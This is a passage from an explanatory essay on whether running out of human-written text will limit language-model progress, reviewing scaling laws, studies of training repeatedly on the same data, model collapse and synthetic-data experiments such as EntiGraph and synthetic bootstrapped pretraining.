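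Ord told 80,000 Hours that every halving of the remaining error takes a million times more computation. He is right that computation must grow much faster than error falls, but the million-fold figure is too high. The 2020 law treated the whole loss as error, but part of it, *E*, is the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, no amount of computation can bring the loss down to 1.5. Only the loss above *E* can be halved, and that takes about 50 times the computation, as long as the data grows too. Ord also argues that the Chinchilla results look even worse, because their curve of loss against computation bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. A constant *E* would produce such a bend, so it doesn't show that the removable part of the loss has become harder to remove.

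The usual reply is that the inputs have grown exponentially. Ord cites Epoch AI estimates that computation rose fourfold a year while algorithmic progress added a factor of three, for a combined factor of about 12. At that rate, a fiftyfold increase takes about a year and a half. He accepts that this made progress over time impressive. Companies could afford training runs thousands of times larger than the largest earlier experiments. The value of a system could also grow much faster than its technical scores, in which case the spending pays for itself.

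The reply holds only while the inputs keep growing. In February 2026 Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that exponentially increasing inputs "can't continue forever". Text is the input with the nearest known limit. Halving the data term takes about 7 times the data with the refitted constants and 11 times with the original ones. The usable stock is about 11 times the size of Qwen3's dataset, so using all the remaining text would halve the term little more than once. Computation can grow further, but money, power and chips limit it too.

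Ord's argument is a reason to expect progress to slow once the inputs stop multiplying, but not to expect a qualitative ceiling, because someone with enough money can still obtain an expensive ability.

### Can an imitator exceed the people it imitates?

One theoretical argument for a ceiling is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, so a perfect model would write as people do, mistakes included, and could never do better than the best author in its training data.

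*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this claim and then shows how a model can exceed the limit. If a model perfectly learns several experts' answers to the same questions and answers at random in the same proportions as they do, its average score equals theirs and so can't exceed the best expert's. But a developer can lower the temperature, a setting that makes the model favour its most probable answers, which amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts. If a hundred chess players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make a variety of different mistakes, a model that imitates them faithfully plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks their most common move plays it every time.

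To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on the written moves of Lichess chess games. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of difficulty. With the temperature close to zero, meaning that the models nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability, the 1000 and 1300 models reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. Most of the improvement came from much better moves in a small number of positions.

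The 1500 model did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since stronger players choose more similar moves and a vote among them corrects fewer mistakes. Consistent with this, they measured less variety in the stronger group's games. But all three models were the same size and played without a board, and none got far beyond 1500, so the limit may lie in the models rather than the data.

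The result shows that an imitator can beat its sources, but it doesn't rule out every ceiling. Voting removes errors that differ from person to person, but not those that nearly everyone shares. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of solutions beyond the ability of a human expert. They do prove that a model can combine experts with different strengths, which is a more promising route for a system trained on the writing of doctors, lawyers and programmers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list skill selection and skill generalization as routes besides removing errors, and find, with simulated experts, that varied training data helps.

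A deeper objection to the ceiling is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from Sutskever. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues. Similarly, someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but predicting the primes requires factoring the product.

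Finzi and colleagues reproduced this effect with sequences from a simple random process. They gave the model some of the probabilities behind each sequence and hid the others. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence, a skill that the program generating the data did not contain. But in a harder version, the computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. A perfect predictor of human text would have abilities that no human has, but developers may not be able to afford to train one.

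### Can a model's own output add information?

The other theoretical argument concerns synthetic data. If *X* is a collection of human text, *W* is whatever in the world that text is about, and *Y* is anything computed from *X*, the data-processing inequality holds that

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

where *I* is the amount of information one thing carries about another. A model trained on human text can therefore produce any amount of new text without adding anything about the world that was not already in the original.

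The theorem is correct, but it doesn't cover how hard the information is to use. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so in this sense a textbook on openings adds nothing to them. Yet people can't play well from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero was given the rules but no human games, and it became stronger than any human by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues argue that the standard theory can't account for what AlphaZero learned, because the theory assumes an observer with unlimited computation.

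Epiplexity is a proposed measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data. It is based on the program that gives the shortest total description of the data, among all programs that run within a given time. The total includes the length of the program and the information needed to fill in what it fails to predict. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, and the remaining information appears random to that observer.

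Computation can increase epiplexity. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied simple rules repeatedly to rows of random bits and trained language models to predict the results. One rule produced patterns that the models learned almost at once, another produced output that looked like noise, and a third produced complex patterns that the models kept learning more about as training went on. The programs for all three rules were about equally short, so processing data can create something worth learning but often doesn't.

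Checking helps to pick out the useful part. Testing a proof or a program is often much easier than finding one, so a model can make many attempts and train on those that pass. If the check involves a laboratory experiment or a real user, the inequality no longer applies, because the result adds information that was not in the original text. The inequality is therefore not enough to establish the data premise on its own. Synthetic data may still fail in practice, and unchecked output can still cause model collapse.

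Epiplexity is also relevant to whether images and video could replace text as training data. Finzi and colleagues estimated that a trillion tokens of text contain more learnable structure than a trillion tokens of images or video. In a smaller test, over 99% of the information in a set of images was random detail, such as exact pixel values. These results weaken the case for treating the world's video as a large reserve of training data, at least for methods that predict it piece by piece.

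A shortage of text looks more serious when measured by epiplexity than by loss. Under a scaling law of Chinchilla's form, Finzi and colleagues calculate that the structure a model can extract with unlimited computation grows with the amount of data, $D$, as $D^{1-\beta}$. With Besiroglu and colleagues' value of *β*, going from 10 to 400 trillion tokens would increase this structure about tenfold but lower the loss by only 0.03. That estimate rests on the same long extrapolation, and epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure helps with a particular task.

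## Experiments that train repeatedly on the same text

The Chinchilla formula doesn't estimate how much training on the same text a second time helps a model, so researchers have had to measure it. They train one model on a deliberately small dataset for several epochs (full passes through the data) and compare it with another trained only on fresh text.

### What a repeated token is worth

The usual reference is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. In one of their largest comparisons, they trained one model for a single pass over 178 billion different tokens and another for four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

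They turned their results into a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

*U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^{*}$ is a fitted constant, about 15.4. Each repeat adds roughly 6% less value than the one before, so even infinitely many repeats have a finite total value. As *R* grows, the exponential term approaches zero and $D'$ approaches $U(1 + R^{*})$, or about 16.4 times the distinct text.

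According to the formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, 16 are worth 10.6, and 40 are worth 15.2. At first, repeated text is almost as useful as fresh text. Repetition still brings useful gains up to about 16 epochs, but by 40, further repetition adds little.

Code can add to a limited supply of English text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the English text with Python programs without hurting the models' scores on English tasks. They suggest doubling a dataset with code and then training on it for four epochs, which gives eight times as many training tokens with little loss of quality.

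The formula's one known flaw is that it allows the benefit of repetition to level off but never to reverse, although some models in the study got worse with too many passes. The team left most of those runs out of the fit. They suspected that better regularization, meaning techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training examples, would prevent the damage.

### Training with scarce text and unlimited computation

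Two years later, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested that suspicion by asking how good a model can get on a fixed dataset with unlimited computation. Their main dataset had 200 million tokens of web text, about 1/180,000 as much as Qwen3's. For a dataset that size, the Chinchilla ratio gives a model with 10 million parameters, but they trained models with 300 million to 1.4 billion.

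The standard recipe of adding epochs and parameters soon stopped lowering the loss. The loss of the 300-million-parameter models fell over the first passes, then rose as the models overfitted. Larger models helped little, and the one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, even after the team tuned the number of epochs for each size. The best loss with this recipe was 3.75.

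A much higher setting for weight decay helped most. Weight decay is a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it up, so it is harder for the model to memorise a passage's accidental details. Developers commonly use a setting of 0.1, but the best settings here were between 0.8 and 3.2, and the larger models needed the highest ones. With these settings, every increase in model size lowered the loss, and a curve fitted to the results levelled off at a loss of 3.43.

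The team then trained ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are averaged. The models in each ensemble trained separately on the same text, with different random starting points and a different order of passages. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that this helps because text contains many clues to what comes next, and one model tends to learn only some of them, while separately trained models learn different ones. Three models of 300 million parameters together beat 3.43, the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Ensembles worked best when each member trained for about twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, which left it somewhat overfitted on its own.

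An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every request. Distillation, which trains a new model on the output of existing ones, avoids most of that compute. An ensemble of eight models generated new text, and a new 300-million-parameter model was trained on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of the same size. The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and takes an eighth of the compute to run.

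Lower loss also brought better test scores. The best ensemble beat the best standard model by about 9% on average across three sets of simple science and common-sense questions. The team ran these tests only after choosing its recipes, so it could not have tuned the recipes to the questions.

### Measured and projected savings

Kim and colleagues expressed these gains in terms of data by estimating how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times the text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is based on the loss of 3.17 that they predict for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models.

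Asymptotes show which recipe would give the best model if size were unlimited, which can differ from the recipe that does best in single runs at sizes people have trained. An ensemble of any number of 150-million-parameter models does worse than one sufficiently large model with strong weight decay. The asymptote is the relevant measure for a developer with plenty of computation and little text.

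But nobody has trained the infinite ensemble. To estimate its loss, the team extrapolated first from at most five members to infinitely many, and then from four model sizes to infinite size, so any error in the first step carries over into the second. Even the simpler asymptote for single models varied by up to 0.02 when they retrained with different random seeds. These uncertainties make the saving of 3.75 the safer figure.

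They repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves imply about the same saving at every dataset size. An eightfold range of dataset sizes is a narrow basis for that claim, which they partly acknowledge by calling the analysis preliminary.

### Disagreements with the 2023 law

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the missing overfitting into the formula. They count every repeated token as fully useful in Chinchilla's data term, but add a separate penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is

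$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *P* is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with each repeat, and it grows faster when the model is large for the amount of distinct text. Past some point, another epoch does more harm than good. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the penalty by about 70%, which helps explain why strong weight decay worked so well for Kim's team.

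Under the 2023 law from Muennighoff and colleagues, most spare computation should go to more epochs. The newer law from Lovelace and colleagues favors a larger model trained for fewer epochs once the budget passes a certain size. In a test with 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed budget, the best setting was 950 million parameters and seven epochs according to the 2023 law, and 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs according to the newer one. The larger model had the lower loss, 2.88 against 2.96.

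However, a larger experiment supports the older advice. With 25 billion distinct tokens and more than 400 times the computation, the 2023 team found that a model 27% smaller than the Chinchilla recipe recommended, trained for more epochs, achieved a lower loss. They compared it only with the Chinchilla recipe, so it is still unknown which of the two newer laws gives better advice at that scale.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that a small dataset hurts large models more than small ones. The Chinchilla formula uses the same data term for models of every size, so it may underestimate how much a shortage of text would hurt the largest models.

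The most pessimistic result for repetition comes from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. Their law, which they call a compute-data law, keeps the idea of effective data but lets the limit on repetition vary with the size of the model and the dataset. It divides training into three regimes:

- In the compute-bound regime, more passes over the same text still lower the loss.
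- In the data-bound regime, repetition has nothing left to give, and only new text helps.
- In the model-bound regime, the model is too small to benefit even from unlimited new text.

The compute-bound regime shrinks as models and datasets grow. Qin and colleagues estimate that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained at about the Chinchilla ratio, and that larger models should be trained for fewer epochs. Under their central estimates, the most that repetition can be worth, measured in fresh passes, depends almost entirely on the amount of distinct text and falls by a factor of about 2.6 for each tenfold increase in that amount. With 10 trillion distinct tokens, unlimited repetition would be worth only a quarter of an additional fresh pass, compared with 15.4 passes under the 2023 law.

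That is a long extrapolation, because the fitted models had at most 600 million parameters and were trained on at most 30 billion fresh tokens. One check suggests that it overstates the harm from repetition. The 2023 comparison found that four passes over 44 billion tokens gave a loss 0.5% higher than one pass over 178 billion, whereas the new law implies a loss about 2% higher. This is only a rough test, because the two studies used different text.

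The compute-data law also appears to contradict Kim's claim of a constant saving, but much of Kim's saving comes from ensembles, which Qin's team did not test. Ensembles might remain useful on large datasets even if plain repetition does not.

### When only part of the data is scarce

Developers rarely have to repeat all their training data. Ordinary web pages may be plentiful while textbooks, or text in a small language, are scarce. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this case in more than 2,000 training runs at Apple. For example, they mixed a limited amount of German with as much English as the model could use. The best number of repetitions for the scarce text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, far above the four epochs many developers treat as a ceiling.

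The two results are compatible because Muennighoff's team repeated the whole dataset, whereas in a mixture the fresh English text keeps the model from overfitting to the German. Larger models overfitted sooner but reached a lower loss before overfitting.

However, repeating only the very best text worked less well than using a larger selection of slightly lower quality, which needed far less repetition. After 30 billion training tokens, models that drew their high-quality portion from the top 10% of a web collection had a loss of 2.33 on high-quality text, compared with 2.80 for those that drew it from the top 1%.

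Mixtures therefore partly make up for a shortage of specialised data, such as the records of professional work that Ho wants to sell. They don't help if the ordinary text runs out too, because then the whole mixture is repeated text.

### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion model hides a random share of the tokens in a passage and predicts them from the text on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model predicts the next token. Because different tokens are hidden on each pass, training repeatedly on the same passage gives the model a different prediction task each time.

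*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, July 2025) reported that diffusion models benefit far more from repeated text than ordinary models do. The team trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens. With 100 million tokens, the ordinary models did best at 50 epochs, with a loss of 3.71, and then overfitted. The diffusion models reached 3.55 at 500 epochs and had not begun to overfit. Using the 2023 formula, the team estimated a decay constant of about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for ordinary ones. For diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as fresh text up to about 100 epochs.

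They also tested why the diffusion models had an advantage. An ordinary model trained to predict the same passages in 16 different orders performed almost as well, so much of the advantage seems to come from the variety of prediction tasks.

This variety takes a great deal of computation. With a single pass over fresh text, diffusion models need up to 16 times as much computation as ordinary models to reach the same loss. The amount of computation needed for diffusion models to overtake ordinary ones grows roughly as the number of distinct tokens to the power of 2.2. If the fitted relation held at 10 trillion tokens, diffusion models would start to do better at about 3.5×10³⁰ operations, some 7,000 times the computation used for Grok 4. The largest dataset in the study had 500 million tokens, so this figure shows little more than that the method would need a very large amount of computation.

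Xu and colleagues dispute that diffusion models have this advantage. Prabhudesai's team had used a weight decay of 0.1, far below the settings that Kim's team found best. At 0.1, with models of 257 million parameters, Xu's team also found that diffusion did better, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model improved to 3.42 and the diffusion model to 3.48. The diffusion figure is only an upper bound on the true loss, so this small difference does not show that the ordinary model is better. The result is best read as a tie, which suggests that weak regularization of the ordinary models explains most of the original gap. However, the diffusion models used the weight decay tuned for ordinary models, so they might have improved further with their own tuning.

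Random masking still helps ordinary models somewhat. Xu and colleagues trained them on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and kept the strong weight decay. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the average loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. Prabhudesai and colleagues had found no benefit from masking the input of ordinary models, but they used weak weight decay and did not train on the intact passages alongside the masked ones.

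### What a saving does to the date

With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, a recipe that needs *s* times less text for the same result delays the date when text runs out by $\ln s / \ln 2.4$ years. Kim's measured 3.75-fold saving would delay it by about a year and a half (1.32 / 0.875), from 2028 to 2029.

| Method | Compared with | Saving in text | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked input | Strong weight decay | 1.3 times | 0.3 |
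| One large model with strong weight decay | Standard recipe | 2.09 times | 0.8 |
| Ensemble of five large models | Standard recipe | 3.75 times | 1.5 |
| Infinite ensemble (projected) | Standard recipe | 5.17 times | 1.9 |

The standard recipe already repeats its text, so these savings come on top of the two- to fivefold allowance for repetition in Villalobos's forecast. That allowance is uncertain. If Qin's law held for the whole usable web, unlimited repetition would add only about a tenth to the web's 130 trillion distinct tokens. The effective stock would be about 140 trillion tokens instead of 400 trillion, and the forecast date would be about fourteen months earlier.

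Computation is the larger obstacle. Training the five-model ensemble took roughly 11,000 times as many operations as one pass with a model of Chinchilla size. At the same multiple, training on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3×10²⁹ operations, nearly 700 times as many as Grok 4 took. Training on 130 trillion tokens would take about 170 times as many as that, because the computation grows with the square of the dataset's size. One large model with strong weight decay needs a tenth as much computation as the ensemble, but that is still far beyond current budgets. Developers could therefore get only part of the saving in data when the text ran out, and the rest as computation became cheaper.

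### Evidence from larger models

The strongest evidence at larger scale is still the 2023 comparison at 8.7 billion parameters. Each run used about 9×10²¹ operations, roughly 54,000 times fewer than Grok 4's training. The comparison supports repeating text a modest number of times, but not the much larger gains in data efficiency from ensembles.

Meta trained Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, for 4.25 epochs, and its loss on unseen text fell throughout. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that Meta did not train a matching model on fresh text, so it is impossible to tell how much the repetition hurt performance. Developers also repeat selected parts of their data. Lovelace and colleagues cite Olmo 3, whose developers trained it repeatedly on curated subsets.

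Kim's team tried their methods on one released model, Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already pretrained on far more text. They trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but part of the gain comes from tuning the training settings for the small dataset while keeping the original settings for the large one. A single copy trained repeatedly on the small dataset with the better settings averaged 35.8%, so the small dataset gave a higher score than the large one only with the ensemble.

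None of these studies tests strong weight decay, ensembles or diffusion with trillions of scarce tokens, though frontier developers may have done so privately. Based on the public experiments, developers with enough computation can probably get several times more from a fixed stock of text than the standard recipe does. The experiments don't show how much of that advantage would remain at frontier scale. Every law fitted to repeated text predicts that the gains from a fixed dataset eventually end.

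## Experiments that train on machine-written text

Once repetition stops helping, a developer can have a model write new text. Kim's team did this on a small scale by training one model partly on the output of eight others. Results from other experiments with synthetic data range from models that got steadily worse to a five- to tenfold saving in training. Most of the difference depends on whether the human text stays in the training set and how closely the synthetic text follows that human text.

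### How model collapse works

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a chain of models, each on the output of the one before. They began with OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, the model then generated the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model in the chain.

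The team measured the results in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on the real articles scored 34. When later generations saw none of the original text, perplexity rose by about 20 to 28 points (the paper's wording is ambiguous, but this is the likelier reading). In one example, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours by the ninth generation. When the team mixed a random tenth of the original data into every generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

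Rare material disappears first, a stage that Shumailov and colleagues call early model collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

Sampling alone can cause this, even if every model is perfect. Suppose a dataset has 100 documents, of which 94 are about football, 5 about chess and 1 about beekeeping. A perfect model learns these proportions and uses them to pick the subjects of 100 new documents at random. The chance that none of them is about beekeeping is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the next model has no beekeeping documents to learn from, so the subject can't return. Beekeeping can also disappear in later rounds, and the chance that it has vanished is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. For chess, the chance is under 1% after one generation but about 40% after ten. Eventually all 100 documents will be about the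 same subject, with a 94% chance that it is football.

A larger dataset protects common subjects but not the rarest ones. Even in a dataset of a billion documents, a subject that appears in only one has a 37% chance of disappearing in each generation.

Real models also add errors because they are too small to represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best possible parameters. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to discard unusual ones even before any sampling error. Their experiment is good evidence that models degrade when each trains on the previous one's output without intervention, but the decline would probably be slower with more varied output.

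### Adding synthetic text without discarding the original

The main reply is *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024). They compared two chains of models. In one, each generation's output replaced the previous training data, and in the other it was added to all the earlier data, including the original. They pretrained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. The loss rose from generation to generation when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

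The accumulating models also had more data, which might have explained their advantage. To check, the team let the entirely synthetic replacement datasets grow at the same rate. Models trained on them still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original text mattered.

A simpler mathematical case shows why. The team analysed a chain of linear regressions, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to data that the last one generated with some random noise. If *c* is the first model's expected error and *n* is the number of generations, then

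$$\text{error with replacement} = c\,n$$

$$\text{error with accumulation} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c \approx 1.64\,c$$

When each new batch of data replaces the earlier ones, the noise from every generation adds up in full. When the batches accumulate, the *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the training data when it arrives, and because the error is squared, its noise adds 1/*i*² as much to the error. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first model's if data is replaced and 1.55 times if it accumulates.

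One weakness of the language experiment is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the children's stories, so the "real" data was already machine-written and unusually simple. Results on other data were less clear-cut. In a test with photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and later models lost details such as glasses.

Accumulation also seems closer to what developers do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta trained successive Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, which suggests that new text is added to the old instead of replacing it. Even with accumulation, their experiments are more pessimistic than real training in one respect, because they add no new human text. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists regular additions of real data as the other main remedy. Developers can keep adding such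 data as long as people keep writing, and they can also filter what they collect. A sudden collapse caused by AI text on the web is therefore unlikely, although new web pages could become less useful than old ones.

But avoiding collapse is much easier than making up for missing human text. In the linear case, every later model is worse than the first, which was trained only on real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise describes a result by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulating too much synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. To replace human text, synthetic data has to improve a model, and there is little reason to expect a plain sample of an earlier model's output to do that.

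### Rephrased, generated and checked text

Developers usually have a model rewrite existing documents, write new ones from prompts, or produce many attempts from which a check selects the good ones. These methods can add different kinds of information to the training data. Training on plain samples of a model's output is less common.

Rewriting a document can remove clutter, explain something more clearly or turn a passage into questions and answers, which may make the content easier to learn. As the information-theoretic objection implies, rewriting can't add facts that neither the source nor the rewriting model contains.

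When a model writes text from a prompt, the content comes from what the model learned in its own training. A smaller model, or one trained on different data, can learn a lot from that text. The strongest model has no better model to learn from, so the text mostly repeats what it already knows, including its mistakes.

Checking a model's attempts can add information the model lacked about which ones were right. Automatic checks exist for programs and proofs, but not for most writing. People provide a weak substitute when they choose which AI-written pages to publish. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list human filtering as a subject for future work.

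### A thousand models trained on mixtures

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), a team at Meta and Virginia Tech, ran the largest controlled comparison of rephrased and generated text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, they trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text came from Common Crawl, and a 7-billion-parameter model produced three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in the clear style of Wikipedia, web pages turned into questions and answers, and textbook chapters written from keywords. The researchers judged each mixture of training text by the model's loss on 15 collections of ordinary English text.

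Neither kind of rephrased text alone was clearly better than the web pages, and textbooks alone were notably worse. Mixtures did much better. At least in the longer training runs, a model trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than one trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled around 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs but rose with scale.

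Larger models didn't necessarily produce better training data. Text rewritten by a model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but text from a model with 70 billion was no better overall, and its Wikipedia-style text was consistently worse. This result fits better with the idea that rewriting helps by cleaning and rearranging the source text than with the idea that it mainly passes on a strong model's knowledge, which should have given the largest model an advantage.

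The headline saving of 5 to 10 times was measured against unfiltered web text, whereas developers already filter their data heavily. Kang and colleagues compare Wikipedia-style rewriting to an aggressive form of filtering. At the trend rate, the full saving would delay the date when text runs out by 1.8 to 2.6 years. But the forecast from Villalobos and colleagues counts only text that passes a quality filter, so applying the full saving to it would partly count the same improvement twice.

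When Kang and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their results, every mixture had a lower projected irreducible loss than unfiltered web text, and the mixture with one-third Wikipedia-style text had the lowest. Stanford HAI's summary of the study says that mixed training is much faster but doesn't surpass real data in the final model's performance. The second claim doesn't match these results. They are only weak evidence in favour of synthetic data, because estimates of irreducible loss are so unreliable, but they don't support the claim that mixtures merely catch up. The study doesn't show whether mixtures would beat well-filtered human text.

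A more serious concern is that synthetic text may help less as models grow. Kang and colleagues held the training data at 50 billion tokens and extrapolated to larger models. In their projections, models trained only on rephrased text fell behind those trained on web pages, and the advantage of making synthetic textbooks one-third of the data seemed to shrink.

The study also bears on model collapse, though it covers only one generation of training on synthetic text. Earlier work had found that even 1% synthetic data could do lasting harm to a small model. Kang and colleagues saw no such harm from rephrased text, but machine-written textbooks did produce some of the damage that collapse theory predicts. Synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text, but the wider vocabulary of web text didn't lead to better results. Cleaner text therefore seems to be worth a modest loss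 of variety, at least for one generation.

Some developers have also used synthetic text to train released models. Kang and colleagues report that Microsoft's Phi series relied on textbook-style synthetic data in pretraining. Phi-4's developers argued that such data particularly improves reasoning in long training runs, where ordinary web text brings diminishing returns, but they acknowledged a weaker grasp of facts and a greater risk of made-up answers. Meta has described training Llama 4 on synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage between pretraining and post-training. These reports show that developers find synthetic text useful, but not how much human text it replaced, because they include no matching model trained on human text.

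### Many descriptions of the same facts

A language model often needs to see a fact in many forms before it can use it reliably, but a specialised document may be the only place where its facts appear. In the dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) tested whether synthetic text could supply the missing repetition. The source material was 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens, and a model had to answer 4,609 four-choice questions about them without consulting them.

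Yang's method, EntiGraph, first has a model list the people, places and ideas in a document. The model then describes how two or three of them at a time are related in that document. Because there are many combinations, the resulting text is far more varied than repeated paraphrasing would produce. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens this way, about 350 for every original token, and Yang continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on them.

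| Model and training | Can look up passages? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | No | 39.5% |
| GPT-4, no further training | No | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, EntiGraph text | No | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | Yes | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, EntiGraph text | Yes | 62.6% |

Training on the original documents alone made Llama slightly worse than no extra training. Plain paraphrases helped, but the benefit grew slowly, and Yang stopped generating them at 38 million tokens. With EntiGraph, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each gain of the same size required multiplying the amount of text by the same factor.

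GPT-4 is much stronger than Llama 3 8B, so the gains might have come from GPT-4's general knowledge. Yang and co-workers therefore repeated the experiment with text written by a model of the same family and size as the one being trained. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4's text at each amount of synthetic text but rose at the same rate, and after 334 million tokens it was still above GPT-4's own score. The researchers also labelled a sample of 150 sentences from the GPT-4 text themselves and found that the source documents supported 94% of the factual ones.

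If one passage connects A to B and another connects B to C, EntiGraph can write out the connection between A and C, which a model trained on the two passages might miss. But a document implies a limited number of connections, so Yang's mathematical model of the process predicts that accuracy will level off, although the experiments hadn't reached that point.

The method is best suited to scarce, valuable documents, such as the records of professional work that Ho expects companies to buy. It would make little sense for the whole web, because popular facts already appear there in many forms, and expanding its 130 trillion distinct tokens at the same ratio would produce about 45,000 trillion.

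### New documents from a fixed dataset

EntiGraph relies on a language model that has already learned from huge amounts of other text. For a stricter test of the data premise, Yang designed synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which tests whether a model can get more out of a fixed dataset without outside help. The method first searches the dataset for pairs of documents on related subjects, then trains a model to write one document of a pair when given the other. This model writes new documents based on those across the whole dataset, such as a programming tutorial based on a research paper. Finally, a fresh model trains on the old and new documents together.

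Yang compared the result with two other models that used the same amount of computation, one trained repeatedly on the original documents and one that had access to 20 times as much distinct human text. On average, the synthetic documents produced 43% of the improvement in question-answering accuracy that the extra human text did for a model with 3 billion parameters, and 58% for one with 6 billion.

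These percentages sound larger than they are, because repeated text is a good substitute for fresh text. According to the 2023 law from Muennighoff and colleagues, 20 passes over a dataset are worth about 12 passes over fresh text. The model with 20 times as much distinct text therefore had only about 1.7 times as much effective data. Under the same law, doubling the distinct text and repeating it half as often would close roughly half the gap. Yang's synthetic documents were therefore worth roughly as much as a second dataset the size of the original. At the trend rate, that would delay the shortage by less than ten months. The size of the gain also depends on how carefully Yang tuned the repetition baseline, since Kim's team found that strong weight decay can improve such a baseline considerably.

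The larger model benefited more, whereas Kang and colleagues projected that larger models would benefit less. The two findings may be compatible. Kang and colleagues had plenty of web text, so the alternative to synthetic data was fresh pages. In Yang's experiment, the alternative was pages the model had already trained on many times, which help a large model less because it overfits sooner. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but Yang's set-up is closer to the situation predicted in the plateau argument.

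### How much human text synthetic data can replace

In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence yet that synthetic data can fully offset the depletion of real data in pretraining. It says that training on synthetic data alone has worked for small models and narrow tasks, but that those gains haven't carried over to large general-purpose models. For post-training, however, it reports growing evidence that synthetic data improves reasoning and the handling of long texts.

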